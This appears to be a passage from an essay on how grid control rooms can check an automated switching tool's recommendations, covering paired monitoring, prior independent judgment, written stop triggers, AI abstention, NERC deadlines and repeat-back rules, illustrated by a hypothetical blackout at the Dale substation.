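People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while each person with a partner checked 85. Those working alone checked slightly more as time went on, and those with a partner checked slightly less. When a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs checked 125. That was 13 more than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

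Two people who each checked as often as the lone participants, and whose omissions were unrelated, would have covered about 137 diagnoses (144 × (1 − 0.22²)). The pairs achieved about half of the gain possible from a second person. The researchers conclude that loafing cancelled the benefit, which goes a little too far because an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real gain of 13 checks. But the second person clearly added much less than multiplying the omission rates would predict.

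The program in that experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two further experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to matter found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Another group also worked in pairs but expected individual feedback. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed single monitors.

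If a person working alone catches a share p of the failures, a 25 percent loss from loafing reduces that share to 0.75p. Two loafing partners whose misses are unrelated then catch 1 − (1 − 0.75p)², which equals p when p is 8/9, or about 89 percent. Above that threshold, the loafing pair catches fewer failures than one person working alone, and below it the pair catches more. In the worked example, where each person alone misses 20 percent of wrong recommendations, each loafing partner would miss 40 percent, and the pair would miss 16 percent even if their misses were unrelated.

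Loafing and dependence are separate problems, and a colleague standing beside the operator may introduce both. Together they would partly explain why Skitka's two-person crews followed wrong recommendations about as often as people flying alone.

Swain and Guttmann thought it was a misconception that workers become much more careless when they know someone will check their work. They knew of no case in nuclear work where adding a checker made the overall result worse. Cymek's experiments don't directly contradict this, since pairs were never clearly worse than individuals, but that alone is a weak reason to pay a second person.

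Adding still more people helps even less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied redundancy in nuclear security. If each extra person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Swain and Guttmann give no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task. In a factory experiment they describe, the first inspection found 45 percent of the defects and the next two each found about 15 percent more. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing.

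The result with individual feedback is the most useful one for a control room. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, also found that people checked for errors more accurately, and spent more time doing so, when they were accountable for the result. A control room can apply these findings by keeping a separate record for each person. The colleague could write down the flow on the supply behind breaker 7 and the time of the reading, and the supervisor could later tell the colleague whether it was correct. If both people instead signed a single statement such as "Recommendation reviewed", each could assume that the other had done the checking.

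### Checking after a partner who is nearly always right

In the experiments above, the two people worked side by side, but a colleague who reviews an accepted recommendation works after the operator and the machine and knows what both concluded.

Cymek and Manzey studied this kind of sequence in 2022, with two people checking the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that the second checkers could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time the second checkers checked less often, and they missed more of the defects the first had overlooked than people who checked alone did. The researchers attribute this to the second checkers knowing how good the first was, which made extra effort seem to add little.

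This is a good argument for blinding, which means hiding the first person's answer until the second has finished. *Double Check on Double Checks* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2019) likewise advises hospitals to have each checker complete a separate assessment before the two compare. It also warns that a checker may defer to a senior colleague. Blinding prevents this only until the answers are revealed, so a junior operator should write down their reading before comparing it with a supervisor's, in case the two differ.

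Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch then replaced the first person with a machine. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks on the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment, and then the robot missed five defects.

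Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. A perfect run by the robot thus raised the miss rate from about 15 percent to 34 percent. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90 percent of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings of their own effort. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot looked without taking in what they saw.

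Computer records may be a poor way to audit peer checks. Software could record that an operator kept the switching log for breaker 7 open for 20 seconds, but the operator could still have missed that morning's entry. Asking the operator to write down the last entry for breaker 7 would be a much better test, because the operator would have to read the entry to write it down.

The evidence is weaker than the gap between 3.30 and 4.23 suggests. The reported test is significant only if one assumes beforehand that the robot could make people worse but never better, as the researchers had predicted. The robot was also a prop that inspected nothing. Still, students with the robot found more defects overall than students working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and students found an average of 3.3 more, so together they found about 98 percent, if the students left the correct marks in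 place. Students working alone found about 80 percent. A factory would accept missing a few more of the machine's errors in exchange for that improvement, but control room operators have to care more about those errors, since one of them could black out a town.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A natural remedy is for the operator to judge the situation before seeing the machine's answer, so that they have something to compare the recommendation with. The best recent evidence on keeping the two judgments apart comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which tested a rule in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has also judged the case alone breaks the tie.

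The researchers applied the rule to ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The separate judgments were more accurate in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

A control room should not simply copy the rule, because when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice and decided for themselves. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77 percent of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

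The reason is how each arrangement settles disagreements. When the AI was wrong, people who had judged correctly on their own kept their answer 80 percent of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, because cases that fooled the AI tended to fool people as well. When the AI was right, people who had judged wrongly adopted its advice only 34 percent of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with it 71 percent of the time.

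Accuracy also counts every error equally. Over all cases, the rule gained about 8 points where the AI was right (0.77 × 10.4) and lost about 2.7 where it was wrong (0.23 × 11.9). The rule therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting right advice. For opening breaker 12, that ratio is well above three, although a tool that is right much more than 77 percent of the time would shift the balance back toward the rule.

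The control room can keep the separate judgments and change how it handles disagreements. Suppose that people judging alone approve 20 percent of the machine's wrong recommendations and object to 10 percent of its right ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule for going ahead | Wrong recommendations that go ahead | Right recommendations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The operator must agree | 20% | 10% |
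| The operator and a colleague must both agree | 4% | 19% |
| If the operator objects, a colleague decides | 36% | 1% |

The 36 percent in the last row is the 20 percent that the operator approves plus a fifth of the 80 percent that the operator objects to. A majority vote suits a task like sorting hotel reviews, where both kinds of error are about equally bad. For a breaker that feeds a town, requiring both people to agree is much safer, but they will hold up nearly one good recommendation in five. These delays matter less if an objection leads to a check of the disputed reading instead of a refusal. At Dale, a disagreement over breaker 7 could end with a telephone call to the maintenance crew.

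Dependence also weakens this rule. If the operator and the colleague are highly dependent, the 4 percent rises to 12 percent, as in the earlier table.

### What to judge beforehand

An operator can say whether a lesion looks cancerous without seeing the AI's answer, but cannot be expected to invent the same switching plan as a program that has searched thousands of arrangements. If the operator's plan differed from the tool's, this would usually mean only that there are several good plans. It makes more sense to have the operator judge the facts on which any plan would depend. For Dale, the order could be:

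1. The tool finds the overload on Line 1 and works out its recommendation, but shows only the names of the substations involved.
2. The operator reads the meters and writes down how much power each of Dale's supplies is carrying.
3. A colleague, who has not seen the meters or the recommendation, reads the switching log and writes down which breakers at Dale are open.
4. The tool shows its recommendation with the flows and breaker positions it assumed.

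The operator has written "0 MW" for the supply behind breaker 7 and the colleague has written "breaker 7 open", but the tool shows 30 MW and "closed". They can notice this mismatch without first sensing that something is wrong. Naming the substation reveals where the tool's planned action would take place, but not what the readings should be.

The arrangement can fail when the operator's first judgment is wrong. An operator who has written down a misread value may defend it, like the people who took up correct advice only a third of the time. Giving the colleague a different source helps because the colleague's record can then conflict with the operator's as well as with the machine's output.

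In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers a similar choice for staff who use AI to help review nuclear plants' risk assessments and safety evidence. He recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment of any safety-significant conclusion before seeing the AI's output. He would require this only where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the extra work. He also wants a named person to be responsible for each judgment, so that nobody can shift responsibility to the team, the procedure or the AI's good record.

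Stein's paper argues from evidence in aviation and medicine. He acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, where large-scale use of AI is still limited. The reviewers he discusses also have months, while an operator with an overloaded line may have minutes. The principle of selecting by consequence still carries over easily, because a control room can ask for a prior judgment on the same actions that trigger its specific checks.

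### The cost in time and people

The earlier example was a 12-hour shift with 40 recommendations, eight of which involve opening a breaker. If the operator and the colleague each need three minutes to find and write down their readings, checking those eight takes 48 minutes of working time, split evenly between them. Checking all 40 would take four hours, which would be hard to justify when most of the recommendations are easy to reverse.

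The check also delays each recommendation by three minutes if the two people work at the same time, or six if they take turns. The delay matters most during an overload. At Dale, the operator can use the time to start shifting generation, which brings Line 1 within its limit without operating breaker 12. Where a recommendation consists only of switching, the line stays overloaded until the readings are finished, and operators have to weigh that against the risk of switching the wrong breaker.

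The staff time needed depends on the rule for when a second person must check. In Berger and colleagues' data, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and only those cases needed a second person. They suggest reserving the most experienced people for them. If two people must agree before a breaker opens, a colleague has to be available every time the operator is ready to go ahead, even when the operator and the AI agree. The colleague has to leave other work for each check, and anyone running a busy desk will be tempted to say yes without looking. A control room that can't spare a colleague eight times a shift should require the check for fewer actions rather than let it become a formality.

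In control rooms with only one operator on duty at night, the second person could be someone at a neighbouring utility or at the substation. They may take longer to reach, but they often have better evidence than a person at the next desk. In 2003, AEP's relay records showed the trip that FirstEnergy's log had missed. A worker standing in front of breaker 7 can check it without using the database.

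When two people are available, dividing the sources between them takes almost no extra time. If the operator and the colleague both read the meter behind breaker 7 and it is faulty, both will get the same wrong reading. Having one read the meter and the other read the log makes the check much more independent, and it still takes six minutes.

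## Deciding in advance when to stop

If the colleague's log reading and the operator's "0 MW" both contradict the tool, somebody still has to halt the switching. "Stop when unsure" applies here, but it works only if the operator feels unsure. Crone's list of risky practices includes keeping quiet about a gut feeling and going ahead while unsure, and both involve an operator who already has doubts.

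A confident recommendation may remove the doubt that prompts people to stop when unsure. The pathology experts who felt surer of themselves with the AI also relied on it more. In a survey reported in NERC's 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence, just over half of the 47 respondents agreed that they would know when an AI tool was giving a bad answer. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about two-fifths to two-thirds. They were also rating themselves, and nobody tested whether they could spot a bad answer. Still, many of them did not claim this ability, which people need if they are to stop when unsure.

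### Five written triggers

A control room can replace the feeling with triggers, which are written conditions that anyone at the desk can confirm as true or false. The table gives one possible set. Its numbers are illustrative, and each control room would have to choose its own.

| Trigger | Possible wording | Who may stop | Safe state | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the tool's tested range | More lines are out of service, or solar output is higher, than in any acceptance test | The operator; the software can also withhold its recommendation | The last arrangement that engineers studied in full | The engineers who support the tool |
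| Stale or conflicting data | A value the plan depends on was typed in by hand, is over five minutes old, or disagrees with a log or meter | The operator or the colleague making the peer check | Breakers stay as they are, and any relief comes from generation | The substation or the maintenance crew |
| Failed state estimate | The latest estimate failed, or the tool used one from before the last switching | The operator | No recommendation from the tool goes ahead, and operators work from meters and the last good study | Computer support and the reliability coordinator |
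| Disagreement with another study | The other study shows an overload that the tool does not, or differs by more than 5 percent of a line's limit | The operator, the colleague or whoever ran the other study | The more cautious of the two results | The person who ran the other study |
| An action the operator cannot explain | The operator can't say, without reading from the screen, what the action will do and what will still supply the customers | The operator or the colleague | The present arrangement, or a plan that engineers have already approved | The shift supervisor, then the planning engineers |

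The reliability coordinator in the third row is the role that MISO had for FirstEnergy in 2003.

Tested ranges are harder to write down than they look, because every input can be within its own range while the combination is untested. For example, testers may have tried record solar output and three lines out for repair, but never both at once. Counting the lines out of service is a crude way to catch this, but an operator can do it in seconds.

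The stale-data trigger should cover only values the plan depends on, which are those for the substations where it would switch something and for the supplies it would rely on afterwards. At Dale, that includes breaker 7. A large grid model may contain dozens of hand-typed values on any given day. If any one of them stopped every recommendation, operators would be stopping all day and would soon ignore the rule.

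The written trigger should include a condition for resuming after a state estimate fails, such as the operator comparing three flows in the new estimate with the meter readings. A restart message from computer support should not be enough. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server without asking the operators whether the alarms worked.

When two studies disagree, choosing the more cautious one follows a rule utilities already have. NERC's *TOP-001-6*, the standard for running the transmission grid in real time, requires them to work to the most restrictive limit when limits differ. Extending this rule to forecasts is sensible, but it doesn't help when the studies show overloads on different lines. Neither study is then the more cautious choice, so the operator has to hold and call.

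The explanation trigger relies most on judgment, although a colleague can hear whether the operator gives an explanation. It also has the biggest drawback, because it blocks the unfamiliar arrangements that make such a program worth having. TenneT's fixed shortlist reduces this problem, since operators can work out the explanations on a quiet day. If an unexplained plan turns up during a shift, operators can send it to the engineers for study, and it may be on the list next month.

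At Dale, only the data trigger would reliably have stopped the operator. The tool was inside its range, and the state estimate may have worked well enough to raise no alarm. A second study would have given the same result as the tool if it used the same database. The operator could also have given a clear but wrong explanation of the action: "Breaker 12 takes 30 MW off Line 1, and Dale stays on the other supply." A control room that adopted only the trigger about explanations, which is probably the one that sounds most like a questioning attitude, would have blacked out the town.

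### Who has the authority

Crone's guide gives operators and technicians the authority to put equipment in a safe condition when they face something unexpected or uncertain, and says senior leaders should support conservative decisions. Utilities give system operators similar powers. *Power Operations Bulletin # 2007* (2025), a procedure from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, gives them "clear decision-making authority" to act, either directly or by instructing others. NERC also requires utilities to let their system operators approve planned outages of monitoring and assessment equipment. Letting them stop using an automated tool whose recommendations they doubt would slightly extend this power.

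Operators with the authority to act may still find it hard to refuse a recommendation, particularly if the tool was expensive and a manager is watching how often people use it. The rule should explicitly allow an operator or a colleague to stop a recommendation without asking anyone.

Fixed triggers limit the freedom that operators normally have. ERCOT (2026) tells operators that the step numbers in its transmission procedure are only for indexing, and that they can reorder, skip or add steps as the situation demands. A trigger need only take away the choice of whether to pause. If going ahead is safer, the operator and the shift supervisor can agree to override the trigger and record the reason. Requiring two people and a one-sentence record keeps the override quick enough for an emergency but discourages its use out of habit.

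### How long a grid can wait

A technician who stops before turning a valve usually leaves the plant as it was, but if an operator stops before relieving an overloaded line, the line keeps heating up and sagging. The written rule therefore has to distinguish stopping a recommendation from stopping work on the problem.

NERC sets time limits on the problem. The Texas procedure that took effect on January 30, 2026 cites TOP-001-6, so operators were working under that version this year. The 30-minute figure comes up in three contexts that are easy to confuse.

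The strictest rule concerns the interconnection reliability operating limit, or IROL. PS-Wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit* defines this as a limit whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. Each IROL has its own maximum time, called Tv, which can be 30 minutes or less. TOP-001-6 forbids a utility to exceed an IROL continuously for longer than that limit's Tv.

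Most limits are ordinary system operating limits, and the standard doesn't set a number of minutes for correcting violations of them. The utility must start its operating plan to correct the violation, and must tell its reliability coordinator what it did. How long a line can carry the load depends on its ratings, and many lines have a higher emergency rating for a limited period.

The second 30-minute limit applies to the interval between checks. A utility must make sure that a real-time assessment, an evaluation of the grid's present condition and its contingencies, is done at least once every 30 minutes. If the last good one finished at 9:50 and the state estimator fails at 10:05, the next is due by 10:20, so the operator has 15 minutes to do it another way. One missed half-hour in a day is a lower-severity violation, and four or more are a severe one.

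The utility must notify its reliability coordinator and the neighbours it knows to be affected when an unplanned outage of monitoring or assessment equipment lasts 30 minutes or more. This reporting deadline is a poor guide to when an operator should call for help. In 2003, 30 minutes was most of the time between AEP's first call and the loss of the first line.

Operators have some room to wait when an analysis fails. Responding to comments on an earlier version of the standard, NERC (2015) described guidance under which operators may rely on an earlier contingency analysis if conditions have not changed significantly. But they need another source to tell them whether conditions have changed, which at Dale is the switching log.

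An operator can work out how much time there is for questions by counting back from the deadline. Suppose the limit on Line 1 were an IROL with a Tv of 30 minutes. The line is 32 MW over its limit, and shifting generation relieves it by half the amount shifted, so the operator needs to shift 64 MW. If the plants can change their output by 4 MW a minute, the shift takes 16 minutes and has to begin by minute 14. If the operator noticed the overload after three minutes and the tool took four more to produce its plan, seven minutes remain. That is just enough time for a six-minute peer check, but not for a call to a maintenance crew that takes ten minutes to answer.

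If the generation shift starts first, the checks can continue until the ramp ends, because the two parts of the tool's plan do not depend on each other. A stop should apply only to the part its trigger concerns, and the written rule should name the fallback and the latest minute it can start.

When no spare generation can relieve an overload, the last resort is to cut off customers. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorizes operators to go as far as shedding firm load, the demand of customers entitled to uninterrupted supply, to bring the grid back within its limits. With breaker 7 open, the tool's plan to open breaker 12 would also shed load, all 60 MW of it, without anyone having decided to. An operator who chose to shed load in Dale would need to drop only 32 MW and would know who had lost power and how to restore it.

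The penalties could still push an operator toward accepting the tool's plan. NERC grades every overrun of a Tv as severe, while TOP-001-6 has no category for acting on an unchecked recommendation. The students Skitka tested already leaned toward whichever source indicated that they should act. A written fallback helps because it gives the operator a way to meet the deadline without relying on the tool.

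### What the stops cost

Most stops will be unnecessary, and this follows from simple arithmetic. Of 100 recommendations, suppose that 2 are wrong, and that the triggers halt 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones:

- wrong recommendations halted: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
- right recommendations halted: 0.1 × 98 = 9.8
- all stops: 1.6 + 9.8 = 11.4
- share of stops that were justified: 1.6 / 11.4, or about 14 percent

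So about six in seven stops delay a sound recommendation. That share depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong and how often the triggers stop sound recommendations. In every row below, the triggers still catch 80 percent of the wrong recommendations.

| Wrong per 100 | Right ones halted | Stops per 100 | Justified stops | Wrong ones missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 11.4 | 14% | 0.4 |
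| 2 | 2% | 3.6 | 45% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.4 | 4% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2.4 | 17% | 0.1 |

As the tool becomes more accurate, a larger share of stops interrupt sound recommendations. When only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, the looser triggers halt about 25 sound recommendations for every bad one, and an operator could work for weeks thinking the triggers never catch anything.

Whether 14 percent is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The triggers halt 9.8 sound recommendations to catch 1.6 bad ones, or about six for each, so they are worth having if accepting one bad recommendation does more harm than six needless stops. At ten minutes each, six stops take an hour of an operator's time. That is a small loss compared with blacking out a town, but it is probably too long to spend avoiding a small generation shift that the operator could reverse. The triggers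 therefore belong on the same consequential actions as the specific checks. During an overload, a needless stop does more harm than the lost time suggests, because the operator may need those minutes.

Each added trigger causes some needless stops, though it is tempting to add one after every incident. Five triggers that each halt 2 percent of sound recommendations would together halt nearly 10 percent if they fired independently (1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096). Control rooms should occasionally delete a trigger, though the people who run safety programs seem to find that much harder than adding one.

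Making stops easier to resolve helps as much as making them more accurate. If the data trigger leads to a one-minute check of the switching log, and the recommendation goes ahead when the log agrees, ten needless stops take ten minutes. But if the trigger sends the plan to an engineer who is asleep at home, even one needless stop is a significant burden.

Managers can easily undermine these triggers by treating a needless stop as the operator's mistake. The operator who stopped because breaker 7's position was hand-typed was right to stop, even if the breaker turned out to be closed. Crone describes a "just culture", in which nobody holds a mistake against an employee who was trying to do the right thing, and a needless stop isn't even a mistake. The number of needless stops is useful for adjusting the triggers, and any test of a crew should include the rate of false challenges. But if needless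 stops appear in an operator's appraisal, operators will stop less often for bad recommendations as well as good ones.

### When the tool declines to advise

Software can apply some of the triggers itself and withhold a recommendation when an input is outside the tested range, a value is too old or the state estimate has failed. Researchers call this AI abstention. It saves the operator some needless work, but it could also change how the operator treats the recommendations that do appear.

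The best evidence on this comes from *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as picking a credit card, and each decision had four or five options, two of them good. They chose, read the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions these people saw only "No advice available." On the last two decisions everyone received advice again, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

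| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| The other 340 | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Abstention made the self-rated experts more receptive to advice and seems to have made the others slightly less so, though that drop could be chance. Among the experts, abstention mostly prevented a decline in acceptance. On decisions where their first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session among experts who always received advice, and rose from 61 to 67 percent among those whose AI had abstained. These figures come from only 182 answers.

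Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention gave the experts a rest from weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment. The experts reported about 20 percent less mental burden, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points. The raw difference was 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

System operators would presumably rate their own skill highly, and might respond like the experts. That would be good if the tool abstained on the right occasions. In the example above, withholding every recommendation the triggers halt would leave 88.6, with 0.4 of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, so operators would be right to accept more of the remaining recommendations.

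The researchers chose the abstentions at random. The advice in both groups always recommended one of the good options, yet the experts accepted more of it from the AI that sometimes abstained. A control-room tool that abstained on the wrong occasions could therefore gain the same extra acceptance. At Dale, a tool that checked only its tested ranges would have withheld a few plans that month, gained some credibility, and then recommended opening breaker 12. The experiment included no bad advice, so it can't show how many people would have followed it. It also lasted about 15 minutes and gave no feedback, whereas operators see what happens on their grid.

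How a tool abstains probably matters too. An empty panel could mean that the tool found no problem or that it could not calculate, the same ambiguity that misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. The researchers' message did not explain why the tool had abstained in that case, and they warn that people may take unexplained silence for a failure. A control room needs something closer to "Overload on Line 1. No recommendation, because breaker 7's position was typed in by hand a week ago." The operator then knows that the overload still needs attention and which breaker to ask about.

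## Passing on an instruction that began as a recommendation

Suppose no trigger stops the Dale plan and the operator accepts it. Nobody can operate breaker 12 from the control room that day, so the operator telephones the Dale substation, where a worker for the local distribution company answers. "Open breaker 12 at Dale," the operator says. The worker repeats, "Open breaker 12 at Dale." The operator says, "That's correct," the worker opens the breaker, and the town loses power.

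Both of them used three-part communication perfectly, but it confirmed only that the worker had heard the order correctly. Crone lists four goals for any communication: people receive the message, they understand it, it leads to action, and it maintains or improves the relationship. Other tools, such as peer check, are used to check that the action is right.

The worker also could not tell from the call that the instruction had begun as a software proposal, which the operator had seen on a screen with a forecast beside it. The operator's order would have sounded the same over the telephone if two engineers had spent the morning studying it. The worker could reasonably assume that somebody had checked how Dale would get its power, but if the operator assumed that the tool had done so, nobody had checked.

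NERC's *Project 2007-02, COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*, which explains the repeat-back rule, cites two older studies of utility errors. One reviewed nearly 400 switching mishaps and attributed about 19 percent of the errors to communication failures. The other put the share at 18 percent among dispatchers from 18 utilities. These figures are a good reason to require repetition, but about four-fifths of the errors had other causes.

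### When a recommendation becomes an Operating Instruction

NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by the people who run the interconnected grid in real time "to change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of part of the bulk electric system (roughly the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations). A discussion of general information or possible options does not count. FERC (2015), the federal regulator that approves NERC's standards, accepted this definition together with the communication standard that uses it.

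An automated recommendation is not an Operating Instruction, because it comes from software rather than operating personnel and proposes an action without commanding it. The Dale plan becomes an Operating Instruction when the operator tells the worker to open the breaker. If the operator opened the breaker from the desk, there would be no instruction. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) treats an operator's own actions and the issuing of Operating Instructions as separate ways to keep the grid reliable.

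The definition also doesn't cover electronic dispatch signals. The drafting team wrote that it did not intend to include instructions from one system to another, and ERCOT leaves electronic dispatch instructions out of its communications procedure. The same 80 MW generation shift would therefore need a repeat-back if the operator telephoned the two plants, but not if the control system sent them new output targets.

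| How the action is passed on | Operating Instruction? | Repeat-back required? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool displays a recommendation | No | No |
| The operator discusses options with a plant | No | No |
| The operator opens the breaker from the desk | No | No |
| The operator gives one person a spoken order | Yes | Yes |
| The operator sends a written switching order or text message | Yes | No |
| The operator gives one order to many people at once | Yes | No, but at least one must confirm receipt |
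| The control system sends a plant a new output target | No | No |

A utility that moves from telephone calls to written orders or electronic signals can lose the repeat-back without breaking any rule. An automated adviser that phoned the substation in a synthetic voice would probably fall outside the rule too, even though the worker would hear an order, because the repeat-back requirement covers spoken instructions from person to person. Utilities may add to NERC's minimum, and one that bought such a tool would need to add its own repeat-back requirement.

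NERC is now changing the definition for a different reason. PJM (2026) presented a draft in July that adds computational load sites, which are large power users such as data centers. According to NERC's (2026) August summary, the companies responsible for these sites would have to comply with Operating Instructions. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. The change would widen the range of equipment operators can give orders about, but it would not turn a recommendation into a command.

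### The repeat-back rule and its exceptions

NERC's COM-002-4, *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, appears to still be in force. ERCOT's procedure, which its staff reviewed in October 2024, follows that version, and NERC drew on it for the 2026 draft.

Under COM-002-4, someone who receives a spoken, person-to-person Operating Instruction must either repeat it, not necessarily word for word, and wait for the issuer to confirm that the repetition is correct, or ask the issuer to reissue it. The issuer reissues the instruction if the repetition is wrong or the receiver asks. If the receiver doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the issuer takes some other action. NERC's *Project 2007-02 Posting 8 Frequently Asked Questions Guide* (2014) lists redialing, calling a different contact and asking another generator as examples.

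Neither person has a set response for an instruction that is clear but seems mistaken. If the worker at Dale asked the operator to reissue the order, the operator would say "Open breaker 12 at Dale" again.

NERC's *COM-003 FAQ* (2013), written about an earlier draft of the standard, explains that orders to many people at once are an exception because waiting for every receiver to answer would cause delay and possible confusion. Written orders must still follow the utility's rules on language, times and equipment names.

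During an emergency, NERC treats every missed repeat-back as a violation. At other times a single miss is not a violation in itself, but the utility must train its operators before they issue instructions and assess at least once a year whether they follow the protocol. ERCOT makes this assessment monthly. Its compliance department reviews about 22 of the roughly 150 Operating Instructions that staff issue each month, mostly by listening to recordings.

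The Dale call would pass such a review, because the reviewers check whether people followed the protocol. They could easily also check whether the instruction in each sampled call began as an automated recommendation, and which readings the operator took before giving it. The recording alone won't show either, so the control room would also need the tool's log and the operator's notes.

The rule also leaves out calls that only pass on information. According to NERC's guide, for example, a plant operator's warning that a generator is about to trip because of a leak is not an Operating Instruction. The Perry nuclear plant's warning to FirstEnergy in 2003 was a similar call. NERC wrote COM-002-4 partly in response to the task force's recommendation to tighten communications after the 2003 blackout. Yet the repeat-back rule would not have applied to most of the calls that FirstEnergy's operators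 discounted, because those calls only passed on information.

The most important call at Dale was also informational. The maintenance crew reported that morning that it had opened breaker 7, and whoever took the call should have repeated the report and corrected the hand-typed entry in the database. A control room can require this for every report of a changed breaker position, which would probably improve the tool's recommendations more than any change in how operators pass them on.

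### The duty to comply and the grounds for refusing

COM-002-4 covers how people communicate, and other standards cover whether the receiver must comply. Under TOP-001-6, distribution companies, generator operators and balancing authorities (which keep generation matched to demand) must comply with each Operating Instruction from their transmission operator. They may refuse only if they physically can't carry it out or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and they must then tell the transmission operator that they can't comply. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) imposes the same duty, with the same exceptions, for instructions from a reliability coordinator.

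These grounds don't clearly cover a mistaken instruction. The list can't include blacking out a town, because operators sometimes have to order companies to cut off customers. The worker at Dale would have a ground if opening breaker 12 endangered the maintenance crew, or if a fault made the breaker unsafe to open. A company that refuses must also be able to produce the requirement it relied on, and thinking the plan looked wrong doesn't count as one.

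But the worker can question the order without refusing it, for example by saying, "Breaker 7 is open here, so Dale will go dark if I open 12. Do you still want it open?" TOP-001-6 sets no time limit for complying, so a ten-second question would hardly count as disobedience. The operator would then either withdraw the order or confirm that cutting off Dale was intended. I think this kind of question is the most valuable thing a human listener adds, and it doesn't depend on the formal right to refuse.

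A listener is useful here only if they know something the operator doesn't, as the worker at Dale might if they can see breaker 7. But the duty to comply may discourage workers from speaking, especially new ones who assume the control room has all the information. FERC has argued that such directives should bind at all times, because a normal situation can become an emergency before anyone recognizes it. That is a good argument for obeying quickly, so the utility has to tell its staff explicitly that it expects questions as well.

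When a control system sends the order electronically, the plant's equipment may follow it without anyone being able to question it. This matters little for a generation shift that the operator can reverse. For a breaker that feeds a town, a control room has good reason to keep giving the order by voice to someone at the site, even when it could open the breaker remotely.

### Saying more than the command

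An operator could make an instruction easier for the worker to question by naming the source of the plan, giving the reason for it, or stating what the operator has checked.

The easiest option is to name the source, as in "This plan came from the switching tool." This is honest, and it leaves a record that lets the control room count how many of its instructions began as recommendations. It may not make the worker more careful, though, since the radiologists followed advice just as often when it was labeled as coming from AI. Knowing that a tool proposed the switching also doesn't tell the worker what to check at the substation.

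The reason is more useful if it includes the assumption that could be wrong. For example, a worker who is told "This takes load off Line 1, and Dale stays on the supply through breaker 7" can check the claim about Dale's supply at the breaker itself. But the message now has two breaker numbers, and a worker who mixes them up may operate the wrong one. Longer messages are also harder to repeat, and the important part is easier to lose.

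A vague statement of what the operator checked can do harm. "I've checked breaker 7" would reassure the worker even if the operator had only looked in the database, much as second checkers grow less careful when they know that the first checker is reliable. "The database shows breaker 7 closed" is better because it names the source and leaves the worker free to contradict it.

Time is a fairly weak objection to these additions. If each of ERCOT's 150 monthly instructions took 20 seconds longer, the total would be 50 minutes a month. A busy switching desk may issue far more instructions, and in an emergency several people may be waiting for the same operator, so a control room could reasonably exempt urgent orders to cut off customers. A bigger risk is that operators will recite the additions without thinking. If every instruction ends with "source and assumptions checked", listeners will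 soon learn nothing from the phrase.

Most of these problems shrink if the operator has the discussion first and then gives a short command. NERC's definition leaves discussion out, and ERCOT's procedure excludes conversation before and after an instruction, so neither restricts what the operator can say in that discussion. The operator could ask, "Before I give you an instruction, what position is breaker 7 in?" The worker would look and answer, "Open. The crew opened it this morning." The operator would then have no reason to give the order.

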